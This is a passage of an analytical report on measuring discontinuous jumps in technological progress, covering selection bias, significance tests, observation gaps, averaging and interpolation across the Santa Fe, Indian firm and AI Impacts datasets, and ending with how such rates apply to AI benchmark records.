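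A proper test would compare precise estimates of the average rate of improvement with imprecise ones based on little data. If researchers publish everything, the imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones. If nearly all of them are higher, the low ones probably weren't published. Even this test would only detect bias in the average rate. Testing for bias in jumps would require the yearly data behind the unpublished curves.

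A better comparison comes from figures that firms had to disclose. *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"* (Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew, 2017) studies Indian manufacturing firms from 1988 to 2012. Indian company law required firms to report production and sales for each product, so the data were available whether or not a researcher found a product's curve interesting. The sample has 2,281 products, and the number of firms varied from about 1,900 in 1991 to about 6,300 in 2006.

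For each product, Dosi and colleagues estimated how the price changed as a firm's cumulative output grew. They set aside 343 products that were already in the first year's data, because they couldn't know how much firms had produced before then. They used prices rather than costs because firms with several products don't report what each one costs to make. Among firms with a single product, prices followed costs very closely.

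The paper reports falling prices for many products and rising prices for "quite a few" others, but gives no overall share for either. Of the 25 products it lists individually, 13 became cheaper with experience and 12 became more expensive. With each doubling of cumulative output, the price of washing machines fell by about 23%, while the price of material-handling equipment rose by about 52%. These 25 products are a selection, so their nearly even split can't be assumed to hold for the full sample. The paper's average coefficient for all products is hard to interpret because it implies that prices fell by two-thirds per doubling, while none of the 25 listed products fell in price by even a third.

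In the Santa Fe data, by comparison, the average yearly change was upward in only two of the 66 series, crude oil and nuclear electricity. Selective publication may account for some of this difference. Dosi and colleagues' explanation is that Indian firms were moving to better products. A firm that replaced a basic helmet with a safer one would report a higher price under the same product name. Their graph for CDs and DVDs shows a sudden price rise in 2000, which they think happened because a firm switched from one to the other.

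Other results fit this explanation. Prices rose more often in science-based industries and among makers of specialised machinery, where firms put more effort into new products. Within each group of industries, prices also rose more often at firms that had spent more on research. So the Indian data avoid one bias but are seriously affected by changes in quality, a problem the Santa Fe collectors tried to limit by requiring a constant unit. A count of jumps in the Indian prices would include many sudden rises caused by changes of model.

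Published research on learning curves includes some unfavourable results. Dosi and colleagues list 30 major works, one of which found no fall in the cost of producing hydrogen, while another found that nuclear reactors became more expensive to build. Any publication bias is therefore not strong enough to keep out all such results.

### Series that failed a significance test

Farmer and Lafond cut the 66 series to 53 with a statistical test for improvement. It compares the drift with the amount by which an average of random yearly changes would typically miss the true value:

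t = |μ| / (K/√(T − 1)) = (|μ|/K) × √(T − 1)

Here T is the number of yearly values, so T − 1 is the number of yearly changes. The test is one-sided, so only a series with falling costs can pass. They kept a series if a technology with no real trend would show such a clear improvement less than 10% of the time. For series of these lengths, that requires a t of at least about 1.3 to 1.4.

The 13 series that failed include six of the ten energy series: nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, onshore gas pipelines, gas-fired power and Brazilian ethanol. The four that remain are solar modules, concentrating solar power, Danish wind turbines and geothermal electricity. Among energy technologies, a count based on the 53 series therefore covers a few kinds of renewable energy and leaves out fossil fuels and nuclear power. Nuclear electricity failed because its trend, though quite clear, was upwards.

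Solar modules and corn show how the test works, because both have 34 yearly values and similar volatilities (0.15 and 0.17). Solar modules have a drift of -0.10, which gives a t of about 3.8, so they pass easily. Corn has a published drift of -0.02, which gives a t of about 0.7. The unrounded drift must give an even lower t, because the published p-value of 0.30 corresponds to a t of 0.53 and a drift of about -0.016.

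Corn may still have improved. Clancy mentions it as a very old technology whose yields keep rising from decade to decade. But its cost fluctuates so much that 34 years isn't long enough to establish a trend.

The test also limits which jumps can appear in the remaining series. With yearly data, a jump of ten years requires a surprise of z = 10|μ|/K, from the formula given earlier. Since |μ|/K equals t/√(T − 1), this becomes:

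**z = 10t / √(T − 1)**

A series that passes has a minimum t, so it also has a minimum z:

| Yearly values | t needed to pass | Smallest possible z for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.7 |
| 16 (the median length) | 1.35 | 3.5 |
| 34 (solar modules and corn) | 1.31 | 2.3 |
| 79 (milk) | 1.29 | 1.5 |

In a series of median length that passes the test, a ten-year jump has to be at least 3.5 standard deviations from the expected change, so ordinary noise will very rarely produce one. For corn, using the more exact drift lowers the required distance from 1.2 standard deviations to about 0.9, compared with 6.7 for solar modules.

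Dropping series can greatly reduce the number of jumps counted. Of the 13 dropped series, 11 have costs that fall at least slightly. If each series has the drift implied by its published p-value, and yearly changes are independent and follow a bell curve, these 11 would produce about 28 ten-year jumps by chance alone, compared with about 0.2 for all 53 remaining series. About 26 of the 28 would come from petrol, magnesium, corn and cane sugar. Petrol's drift is so close to zero that a 1% fall in one year would count as a ten-year jump.

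The significance test lowers the number of jumps measured in years, mainly by removing false ones. Its effect on jumps measured in standard deviations could go either way. The test removes 241 of the 1,190 yearly changes, but there is no obvious reason why those changes should be more or less extreme than the others relative to their own volatility.

The same test would also remove the clearest kind of jump. Suppose a product's cost changes in only one year, when its logarithm falls by J. Over N yearly changes, the average fall is J/N and the standard deviation is J/√N. Dividing the standard deviation by √N gives a standard error of J/N, so t is exactly 1, regardless of the size of the fall or the length of the series. A product whose cost fell by 99% in one year would therefore fail the test if its cost stayed the same in every other year, although two equal falls would be enough to pass.

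The 13 dropped series are therefore worth plotting before they are excluded. Any series that is flat apart from a single large fall belongs in the count.

A smaller problem is that the test assumes yearly changes are independent, although Farmer and Lafond found that large changes tend to carry over into the next year. Allowing for as much carry-over as they assume in their solar forecast would reduce every t by about a quarter, and the two aluminium series and sorbitol would then fail the test as well.

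The test also relies on hindsight, because it uses each series up to its last year. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known which products would show a clear improvement by 1972. Even with this advantage, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. An analyst can avoid the problem by applying the test only to the early years of each series and counting jumps only in the later years, though few of these series are long enough to split this way.

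### Why more series don't remove a shared bias

Nagy and colleagues argue that with many independent datasets, the biases should be random. Errors do tend to cancel if some authors' figures are too high and others' are too low, but not if every author prefers the same kind of curve.

Suppose one technology in five has a jump, and researchers publish every smooth curve but only half of the curves with a jump. Then about 11% of published curves contain a jump. In a sample of 66 published curves, the share could easily be 6% or 17%. In a sample of 6,600, it would be very close to 11%, still only about half of the true figure, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for the unpublished curves.

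The Indian data also give a reason to doubt that related series are independent. Dosi and colleagues found that in 90% of cases where a firm made several products, all of its prices moved similarly as output grew.

Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of the 53 series and showed that a few unusual series hadn't produced their result. But this check can't reveal a bias that all 53 series share, including any bias from leaving technologies out of the collection. In the example above, any random half of the published curves would also have jumps in about 11% of cases.

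Adding series is more informative than removing them. An analyst can restore the 13 dropped series and see how much the count changes, or run the same calculation on data collected differently, such as the six markets that Sood and colleagues studied. If the rates are similar, selection is less likely to explain them.

### Collections chosen for their jumps

The AI Impacts collection has the opposite bias because its researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts describes the cases as "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, and this skew almost certainly raises their measured frequency. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity.

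This figure is a rough upper bound for similar trends. The true frequency could be far lower, since ordinary trends had little chance of getting into the collection. But AI Impacts notes that it examined some trends over fairly short periods, so those trends may contain more jumps than it found. Although the researchers had picked them as promising, 18 of the 38 trends had no discontinuity of even ten years, so a technology's reputation for sudden progress seems to be a poor guide to whether its data contain a jump.

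In an essay, Nuño Sempere tried to get a less biased sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the list. With only 50 technologies, the 95% confidence interval from chance alone is roughly 13% to 38%.

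Sempere's list is a better sample, though its measurements are weaker. It includes technologies without good figures, so the estimate isn't limited to things that are easy to measure. But Sempere admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them, and suggests combining many people's assessments. The list also has some survivorship bias because, although it includes perpetual motion machines, most failed inventions never get an article about their history.

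Sempere also made a stricter estimate to compare with AI Impacts' 32%. If a third of the 12 big discontinuities turned out to be large and robust on closer investigation, that would leave four, or 8% of the list. Sempere thought this standard might be too strict, because it excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation replied that the two percentages describe different stages of a search. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that proved large and robust once researchers had collected the data. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would look like strong candidates. If that's right, the two can be multiplied, which gives 8%. This matches Sempere's stricter guess because Sempere had also used a factor of about a third.

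The commenter then compared the two lists. The AI Impacts investigation had also covered eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which Sempere had rated as plausibly big. It confirmed three of these seven, all of them large and robust. That is 43%, which would raise the 8% to about 10%. But with only seven cases, the true share of candidates that hold up could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%, which would put the final figure between about 2% and 20%.

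The commenter also objected that the entries on the list differ greatly in breadth, from a whole field like robotics to a single product like condoms. If each narrow technology had a 5% chance of a jump, a field made up of ten independent ones would have a 40% chance of containing at least one. The frequency for a single technology could therefore be much lower than Sempere's figures. The commenter wasn't sure, but thought it plausible that AI should count as a broad field, in which case the higher figure might be about right.

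Sempere tested this by splitting the list into 21 broad entries and 29 narrower ones. Big discontinuities were equally common in both groups, at 24%. Medium ones were more common among the broad entries, at 29% compared with 10%. Sempere suggested that broad fields may have more places where an advance can happen, but that each advance moves the whole field less. With only five big discontinuities among the broad entries and seven among the narrower ones, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

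AI Impacts' own figure also depends on whether trends or areas are counted. Its 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity belong to nine of the 21 areas it investigated, so the share is 32% of trends but 43% of areas. Comparing either percentage with Sempere's 8% requires first deciding whether the question is about a single measure, a technology or a whole field.

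## Checking the gaps between observations

The number of jumps in a series also depends on how often someone measured the technology. The Santa Fe data are yearly, while AI Impacts' series mostly have a point whenever someone set a record. About half of AI Impacts' 88 discontinuities of ten years or more came at least six years after the previous data point, and 31 came more than ten years after it. Those 31 include 19 of the 39 large discontinuities but only 4 of the 20 robust ones.

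### Why long gaps produce more jumps

Suppose the price of solar modules is known only every nine years, and over one gap it falls by 85%, a log change of -1.9. At the usual drift of -0.10 a year, that fall would take 19 years, so the price ends the gap ten years ahead of its trend. If the price fell by the usual 10% or so in eight of the years and by two-thirds in the other, yearly data would show a ten-year jump. If it fell by 19% every year, each year's fall would put it only 1.1 years further ahead of its trend, and an analyst with yearly data would find no jump.

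Both histories give the same total because, at a fixed past rate, the discontinuity across a gap is the sum of the yearly discontinuities inside it, including random fluctuations. A ten-year discontinuity in solar prices requires a log change of 1.0 beyond the expected one, however far apart the observations are. The typical random change grows with the square root of the gap, from 0.15 over one year to 0.45 over nine. The table uses the earlier formula, z = 10|μ|/(K√n), where n is the gap in years.

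| Years between observations | z needed for a ten-year jump in solar prices | Chance of one per gap from noise alone | Log change needed, compared with the usual one for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | practically none | 11 times |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,300 | 3.5 times |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1 in 76 | 2.1 times |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1 in 11 | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1 in 4 | 1.1 times |

These chances assume that the analyst knows the drift and volatility exactly. They are higher for a slower series. For primary aluminium, a "jump" requires a z of 2.5 with yearly data but only 0.8 with nine-year gaps, so about one in five nine-year gaps would contain one by chance.

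In 1974, Concorde raised the record passenger speed across the Atlantic from 486 to 1,035 knots, which put it 19 years ahead of the trend. But the previous record was 15 years old, and AI Impacts' researchers didn't judge the discontinuity robust, partly because speeds could have risen more gradually during that gap.

### A bridge, a pyramid and a thousand years of books

The longest bridge span rose from 105 feet in 27 BC to 236 feet in 1377, about an inch a year. Then the Chakzam Bridge in Tibet reached 449 feet in 1430. At the old rate, the extra 213 feet would have taken 2,283 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* lists a discontinuity of 2,230 years, which is 2,283 minus the 53 years the increase actually took.

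If builders had finished an unrecorded span of 340 feet in 1403, this result would become two discontinuities, of about 1,090 and 640 years, instead of one of 2,230. So a gap in the record can make a jump look bigger while reducing the number of jumps. AI Impacts warns that the sizes of the bridge discontinuities, and even which bridges count as discontinuities, depend on the choice of trend. The Chakzam Bridge result was more robust than some others when the researchers tried different straight lines, but that doesn't test for missing bridges.

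The Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, came 1,350 years after the previous observation. The tallest known structure had grown from 5 metres in 10,000 BC to 13 metres in 4000 BC, and the pyramid was 62.5 metres high. If the earlier growth was exponential, reaching that height at the same rate would have taken another 9,860 years. Subtracting the 1,350-year gap leaves a discontinuity of 8,510 years. The researchers described the data as old and sparse in their notes, but still counted the discontinuity as robust.

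Their judgement has some merit. Even if builders had raised the record steadily throughout the 1,350 years, the growth rate would have been about seven times the earlier one. If the recorded heights are right, progress must have sped up at some point, but we can't tell from the data whether it did so in one step.

Book production is a weaker case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses the number of books made in the previous hundred years, sampled every 50 or 100 years from 600 to 1800. It finds five discontinuities of more than ten years, four of them of more than a hundred. Only nine data points up to 1550 had at least two earlier points to set a trend, and five of those nine were discontinuities. When points are a century apart, logarithmic growth only 10% higher than usual is enough to produce a ten-year discontinuity. The report does not classify any of the five as robust.

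AI Impacts also finds that the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. This faster growth alone could produce a large discontinuity. A century at the new rate yields as much growth as 242 years at the old one, which would put production 142 years ahead of the earlier trend. With yearly data, the first year at the new rate would be only 1.4 years ahead. The printing press may well have caused a sudden jump too, but figures a century apart can't distinguish a jump from faster growth.

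### How AI Impacts dates progress

AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed years, so a step exactly on trend never counts as a jump, however long the gap before it. This lowers the count, often by a lot, but it removes only the expected progress. Random variation remains, so the chances in the table still rise with the length of the gap.

AI Impacts dates an uncertain record to the latest possible year, which has a less predictable effect. Suppose the last record was set in 2005, and the next came sometime between 2010 and 2015 and was worth 16 years of progress at the past rate. Dated to 2010, it would be 11 years ahead and would count. AI Impacts would date it to 2015, making it only 6 years ahead, so it wouldn't count.

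However, the later date shortens the gap before the next record. If another 12 years' worth of progress arrives in 2016, it is 6 years ahead when measured from 2010 and 11 years ahead when measured from 2015. Here the rule moves the jump from one record to the next without changing the number of jumps. With slightly different numbers, it could add or remove one. The later date also makes past progress look slower, so the next step looks slightly larger still.

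### What yearly averages do to a jump

Even yearly data can blur a sudden change, because many yearly figures are averages. *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation* (Crawley, 2019) gives the example of a household whose salary doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 halfway through a year. Its reported income for that year is $75,000, so the annual data show two rises of $25,000 instead of one of $50,000.

Yearly averages split a fall in price in the same way. If the price of a solar module drops from $2 to $1 on 1 July, its average is $2.00 the year before, $1.50 that year and $1.00 the year after. In dollars, the largest yearly change is half the true one. In natural logs, one change of -0.69 becomes two, of -0.29 and -0.41. Given the usual drift and volatility of solar module prices, one surprise of 3.9 standard deviations becomes two, of 1.3 and 2.0.

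With a threshold of three standard deviations, an analyst would therefore detect this halving only if it came in roughly the first eight weeks of the year or the last fourteen. Adding the two yearly changes together doesn't help much, because it restores the full size of the fall but also brings in two years of noise, so the surprise is still only about 2.1 standard deviations. It is better to look for monthly or year-end prices.

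Averaging also affects the volatility against which the analyst judges a jump. The economist Holbrook Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, showed that averaging a random walk creates a correlation between successive changes, even if the original changes were independent. The calculation is short:

1. Suppose a shock arrives when a fraction s of the year remains. A share s of it appears in this year's change in the average, and the remaining 1 − s appears in next year's.
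2. Each yearly change therefore contains parts of two years' shocks. If shocks are spread evenly over the year, the average of s² is 1/3, and so is the average of (1 − s)². The variance of the changes is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of its true value.
3. Two successive changes share the shocks of one year. The average of s(1 − s) is 1/6, so their covariance is 1/6 of the true variance.
4. The correlation is 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 0.25.

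Crawley notes that the correlation is still 0.23 if shocks arrive only once a quarter, so the result doesn't depend on continuous prices. *NYSE Price Correlations Are Abitrageable Over Hours and Predictable Over Years* (2023) derives the same two-thirds for share prices. Ahmad and Paya (2020), in *Temporal aggregation of random walk processes and implications for economic analysis*, found that exchange rates at different frequencies also fit the theory.

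Averaging reduces the variance to two-thirds of its true value, so measured volatility is about 18% too low. It also splits a small jump into two parts. If the jump comes in the middle of the year, each part is half its size, and its z falls by about 39%. If it comes on a random date, the larger part is on average three-quarters of the jump, and z falls by only about 8%. Averaging therefore has a modest effect on a count over many series, but it can easily hide a particular jump.

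### Whether averaging explains the correlation in the Santa Fe data

Farmer and Lafond say that their yearly figures are often averages, and they cite Working's result as one reason to expect correlated changes. To allow for this, they write each yearly log change as μ + v + θv′, where v is this year's shock, v′ is last year's, and θ is the share of a shock that carries over into the next year.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" estimates θ, the share of one year's random shock that carries over into the next year's change, in two ways. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies, weighted by the number of forecasts each one supplies, gives 0.25. Simulating forecasts with different values of θ gives 0.63 as the value that best reproduces the size of the real forecast errors up to 20 years ahead. The paper's statistical tests reject 0.25 but do not reject 0.63.

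The following comparison with Working's result is this report's own calculation. In the model, the correlation between successive changes is θ/(1 + θ²). Averaging alone would produce a correlation of 0.25, which gives a θ of about 0.27, almost exactly the lower estimate. A θ of 0.63 implies a correlation of 0.45, nearly twice as large. If the higher estimate is right, something besides averaging must also link one year's change to the next. For example, a new process may take several years to spread through an industry.

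It is hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth. Farmer and Lafond caution that θ is poorly estimated in such short series, and the individual estimates vary widely. DNA sequencing has a θ of 0.26, which yearly averaging can't explain because its figures come from a single month each year. With only 12 yearly changes, that value could easily be due to chance.

Whether shocks carry over matters for long gaps, because noise builds up faster if they do. With a θ of 0.63, a ten-year jump in solar prices across a nine-year gap has a z of 1.7 instead of 2.2. The chance that noise alone produces such a jump rises from 1 in 76 to about 1 in 20.

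### Series that list only records

A record series includes only years in which performance improved. This affects the count in several ways, and the Washington Monument is an example of the largest effect.

When the Washington Monument was finished in 1884, it raised the record for the tallest structure from 160 metres, set in 1311, to 169. At the past rate of progress, the extra 9 metres would have taken 679 years. Subtracting the 573 years since the last record puts the monument 106 years ahead. If the series had a value for every year, with 160 metres repeated until 1883, the last observation would be only one year old, and the same calculation would put the monument 712 years ahead.

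Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first compares the monument with the level the long-run trend would have reached by 1884. The second compares it with what someone in 1883 would have expected for 1884, given the long-run rate. To compare yearly data with AI Impacts' results, an analyst should measure elapsed time from the last improvement, not from the last observation. This matters especially for data like those of Sood and colleagues, which include many years without improvement.

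Record series also leave out recoveries. AI Impacts has a separate series for the tallest freestanding structure still standing, where the height can drop when a building is lost. This series has discontinuities of 138 years for Beauvais Cathedral, 224 for St Nikolai and 307 for Rouen Cathedral. None of these appears in the record series, which seems reasonable because builders had already built higher in 1311.

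For costs, a record series removes some false jumps but keeps others. If a price rises from $1.00 to $1.20 and then falls to $0.90, the yearly data show a 25% fall, while the record series shows a 10% fall over two years. But if a glut pushes the price down to $0.50 for one year, that price is a new record low and stays in the series. The series then omits the later return to normal, which is the best evidence that the fall was temporary.

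### Filled-in years and short series

Some historical sources fill in missing years by linear interpolation, which means drawing a straight line between the known values. A series may then look complete when it contains only a few widely spaced observations. For example, the US Census of Manufactures collected figures only every ten years from 1869 to 1899, then every five years until 1914, and every two years until 1919. Statisticians have also interpolated some of the price indexes used to adjust old figures for inflation.

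Dezhbakhsh and Levy (2026), in *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate*, worked out how interpolation affects several kinds of series. They show that it makes American output before the First World War look less volatile than it was, though some economists had suspected the opposite. If a random walk is observed only once every s years, interpolating the years between cuts the variance of its yearly changes to 1/s of the true figure. It also makes successive changes look far more alike than they were.

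If a series has one real value per decade and the rest are interpolated, its measured volatility is about 32% of the true figure. A cost of $100 that halves in a single year may appear as ten falls of $5 each, or between 5% and 9% a year, with no jump. Interpolation can also create a false jump if the source later switches to real yearly data. An ordinary change of one standard deviation will then look more than three times as unusual as it is, because the earlier years seem steady.

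Equal changes in several successive years are a good warning sign that someone filled in missing values. An analyst who finds them should check the original source, delete any filled-in values and treat those years as a gap. Nagy and colleagues' rule against missing years wouldn't catch values that an earlier author had already filled in.

A short series also makes the earlier trend uncertain. Even with the 33 yearly changes for solar modules, the 95% confidence interval for the drift runs from about -0.15 to -0.05, so a halving of the price in one year could be anywhere from 3.5 to 14 years ahead of the true trend. With only five yearly changes and the same volatility, the interval would run from -0.29 to +0.09, and the analyst couldn't be sure that the price had been falling.

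Long gaps make this worse, because an error in the drift is repeated for every year of the gap. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the variance of a forecast n years ahead is

K²(n + n²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from random shocks and the second from uncertainty about the trend. For a nine-year gap and five earlier changes, the terms are 9 and 16.2, so the uncertain trend contributes more than the shocks do. The chance of a false ten-year jump in solar prices is then about 1 in 8 per gap, compared with 1 in 76 if the trend were known.

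AI Impacts accepts as few as two earlier points, which are enough to calculate a rate but not to show how much the series usually varies around it. Of the 88 discontinuities, 20 rest on a trend of just two or three points, and of those 20, only the three for the Pyramid of Djoser are robust.

### Comparing collections with different gaps

An analyst can't recover the missing years of a sparse series, but can remove years from a dense one and see what happens to the count. The procedure is:

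1. List the gap before each observation in both collections, and mark any values that are averages or filled in.
2. Choose a typical gap from the sparse collection, and keep only the values of the dense series that are that far apart.
3. Repeat this for every possible starting year.
4. Count the jumps with the same rule each time, and report the yearly count alongside the counts from the thinned series.

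Here is an invented product with 13 yearly prices:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $96 | $92 | $88 | $85 | $82 | $47 | $75 | $72 | $61 | $52 | $44 | $38 |

The price falls by about 4% a year at first, drops sharply in year 6 and recovers in year 7. From year 9, it falls by about 15% a year. Suppose the other collection typically has four years between observations. The table below uses AI Impacts' method with an exponential trend and a minimum of two earlier points.

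| Years used | Prices | Jumps of ten years or more | Largest discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 prices | 1 | 13 years, in year 6 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | $100, $85, $72, $38 | 1 | 12 years, in year 12 |
| 1, 5, 9 | $96, $82, $61 | 0 | 3.5 years, in year 9 |
| 2, 6, 10 | $92, $47, $52 | 0 | None, because the price rose |
| 3, 7, 11 | $88, $75, $44 | 0 | 9 years, in year 11 |

The first two rows have the same count but record different events. In the yearly data, the jump is the price drop in year 6, which looks like a temporary glut because the price recovered. The four-year data starting in year 0 skip that drop, but the faster decline after year 8 appears as a jump. With the other three starting years, there is no jump. An analyst who tried only one starting year could easily conclude that spacing made no difference.

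If the sparse collection lists only records, the dense series also needs to be limited to records, which here are prices lower than every earlier one. The record series still has a jump in year 6. Its next price, $44 in year 11, is behind the trend because the drop has made past progress look so fast, so the faster decline goes unnoticed.

The Santa Fe data allow only a limited version of this test. At a spacing of six years, the typical gap before AI Impacts' discontinuities, a series of median length has only two or three of its 16 values left, which leaves at most one step to judge. Solar modules and corn have five or six values left each, and milk has 13 or 14. It makes sense to run the test on the eight series with more than 30 values and to report each result separately, since milk would supply a large share of the steps in a pooled result.

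## Estimating how often jumps occur, and applying the rate to AI

Even after an analyst has settled on a metric, a sample and a spacing, the rate of jumps depends heavily on what the number of jumps is divided by. From the same 14 large robust discontinuities, AI Impacts reports rates of 32% of trends, 0.001 per trend per year, and 1.4% of new data points.

### Trends, years or data points

The 32% is the share of trends, 12 out of 38, with at least one such jump in their recorded history. A trend that covers three years counts as much as one that covers twelve thousand, although the longer one had far more chances to jump. The figure doesn't measure how long you would have to wait for a jump.

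AI Impacts calculated the yearly figure of 0.001 by dividing the number of jumps in each trend by its length in years and averaging the results, leaving out trends where the comparison made little sense. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has a single jump in 10,000 years. Their rates are 1% and 0.01% a year, which average about 0.5%. Adding up the jumps and the years first gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or about 0.02% a year, which is 25 times lower.

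The pooled rate that AI Impacts gives for its own data is also about 0.02% a year. If that rate is based on the same 14 jumps, the trends must add up to about 70,000 years. One of the trends in structure height starts in 10,000 BC, so it accounts for about 12,000 of those years. AI Impacts warns that the pooled rate depends heavily on how many early millennia with poor data are included.

The 1.4% is the share of data points that were large robust jumps, or about one in 70. Most of these series list only records, so a new data point usually means that someone has beaten the previous best. Since 1.4% is 14 times the yearly rate of 0.1%, a data point in this collection represents very roughly 14 years.

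To see how much the choice matters, take an imaginary technology that people track for ten years, with two new records a year:

| Rate from AI Impacts | Question it answers | Implied chance of a large robust jump in the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 32% of trends | Has a trend like these ever jumped? | 32%, if ten years count as a whole trend |
| 1.4% of new data points | Is a given new record a jump? | 25% |
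| 0.1% a year, averaged over trends | Does a typical trend jump in a given year? | 1% |
| 0.02% a year, pooled | What share of all recorded years had a jump? | 0.2% |

The first two rows are too high for this technology, because using them means treating ten years as a full history and a six-month step as a 14-year one. The yearly rates fit the question better, though they differ by a factor of five. All four rates are also inflated because AI Impacts deliberately searched for jumps.

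Another of its figures avoids some of these problems. On average, 14% of the total progress in a trend came from large robust jumps, or 16% if progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding a thousand years of little progress to a trend, or splitting one record into three smaller ones, would barely change that share. But the share doesn't predict when a jump will come, and it averages many trends that had no jumps with a few dominated by them. Among trends with at least one jump, the share is 38%.

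### How little the Santa Fe data can rule out

The Santa Fe data look like a good check on these rates, because nobody chose the technologies for their jumps. The 53 improving series that Farmer and Lafond used contain 949 yearly changes.

Suppose an analyst went through all 949 and found no jumps. If the true chance of a jump is p per technology-year, and the years are independent, the chance of finding none in N years is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

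**p ≈ 3 / N**

With 949 technology-years, the upper bound is 0.32% a year, or about one jump every 300 years. That is three times AI Impacts' average of 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would still be a 39% chance of finding no jumps in a sample this size. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 technology-years without a jump, and lowering it to 0.02% would take 15,000. A single jump in the existing data would raise the bound to 0.5%.

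The bound is also too optimistic because it assumes that every change is usable and independent. An analyst needs some of the earlier changes to establish a trend, so those can't be tested for jumps. Of the 949 changes, 574 are in chemicals, many of which depend on oil or gas and come from the same 1972 book. If a fall in the oil price can move a dozen products at once, a year without a jump in any of them is closer to one observation than to twelve.

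The table shows how the bound changes under different assumptions. The last two rows are deliberately crude because nobody has measured how closely jumps in these chemicals coincide.

| Assumption | Effective technology-years | 95% upper bound, if no jumps |
|---|---|---|
| All changes usable and independent | 949 | 0.32% a year |
| At least five earlier changes needed | 684 | 0.44% |
| At least ten earlier changes needed | 429 | 0.70% |
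| All changes usable, but every four chemicals behave as one | about 520 | 0.58% |
| All changes usable, but all chemicals behave as one | about 415 | 0.72% |

The data also come from a shared period, and adjusting N cannot correct for that. Data on a thousand more chemicals from the decades before the oil shock would be little help in estimating how often prices jumped in the 1980s.

AI Impacts' rates are also hard to compare with the Santa Fe data because they cover only jumps of at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. The median cost series among the 53 falls by about 7% a year, so a jump that large would require its cost to drop by a factor of more than a thousand within one year. We learn almost nothing from finding no such drop. The Santa Fe data are more informative about ten-year jumps, which would be a fall of about 54% for the same series, but AI Impacts doesn't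 give a yearly rate for those.

### What the heavy-tails test can detect

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than a bell curve implies. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but 949 changes are too few to show that jumps are rare.

To see what heavy tails would do, they simulated technologies whose yearly shocks followed a Student distribution with 3 or 7 degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean more extremes. Here is how many improvements of four standard deviations or more each distribution would produce in 949 technology-years, if all of them have the same volatility:

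| Distribution of yearly shocks | One such improvement every | Expected number in 949 technology-years |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 31,600 years | 0.03 |
| Student, 7 degrees of freedom | 940 years | 1 |
| Student, 3 degrees of freedom | 320 years | 3 |

The rates of extremes in the first two rows differ by a factor of more than 30, but that is a difference of only about one event in the whole collection, so moderately heavy tails could easily go unnoticed.

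Farmer and Lafond wanted to explain why forecast errors were larger than a simple random walk predicts, not to count extreme changes. Heavy tails would mostly affect short forecasts, but the actual errors were too large at every forecast horizon. They therefore concluded that heavy tails were not the main cause, which does not rule out rare jumps.

Their method also makes a single real jump hard to distinguish from chance. They estimated volatility from just five earlier changes, so by chance alone, progress should be faster than forecast by three or more estimated standard deviations in about 18 of the 684 one-year forecasts.

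### Why a historical rate is hard to apply to AI

AI differs from most of the Santa Fe technologies in two ways that affect the count. Its series mostly track performance instead of cost, and they gain a data point with each model release instead of each year. If a company releases six small upgrades instead of one large one, the same progress produces six data points instead of one. Multiplying AI Impacts' 1.4% by the number of releases would therefore make jumps look more likely because the company releases models more often.

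Many AI tests also have a ceiling. Suppose accuracy on a test has been rising by 5 percentage points a year and stands at 80%. At that rate, only four years of progress are left, so no model can score ten years ahead of the trend, however good it is. Once scores approach 100%, the series flattens even if models are still improving.

Some measures have no ceiling, such as the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy, but the rate of progress they show can depend on the accuracy chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the computing power needed halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, but every 0.67 months for 88%. A fourfold cut, or two halvings, would therefore represent about 15 months of progress at the lower threshold and about six weeks at the higher one.

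AI Impacts' collection includes two areas of AI, chess and image recognition, and neither has a jump of ten years. The chess series is fairly long, but the image-recognition series is much weaker evidence because it has only two years of results before AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known competition in 2012. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend whether the researchers used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

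### A record on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score, so it can still measure progress after models master a particular test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

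Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate:

1. The gain is 174 − 169 = 5 points.
2. Five points represent 5/14 of a year, or about 4.3 months.
3. The discontinuity is 4.3 months minus the time since GPT-6 Astra set its record.

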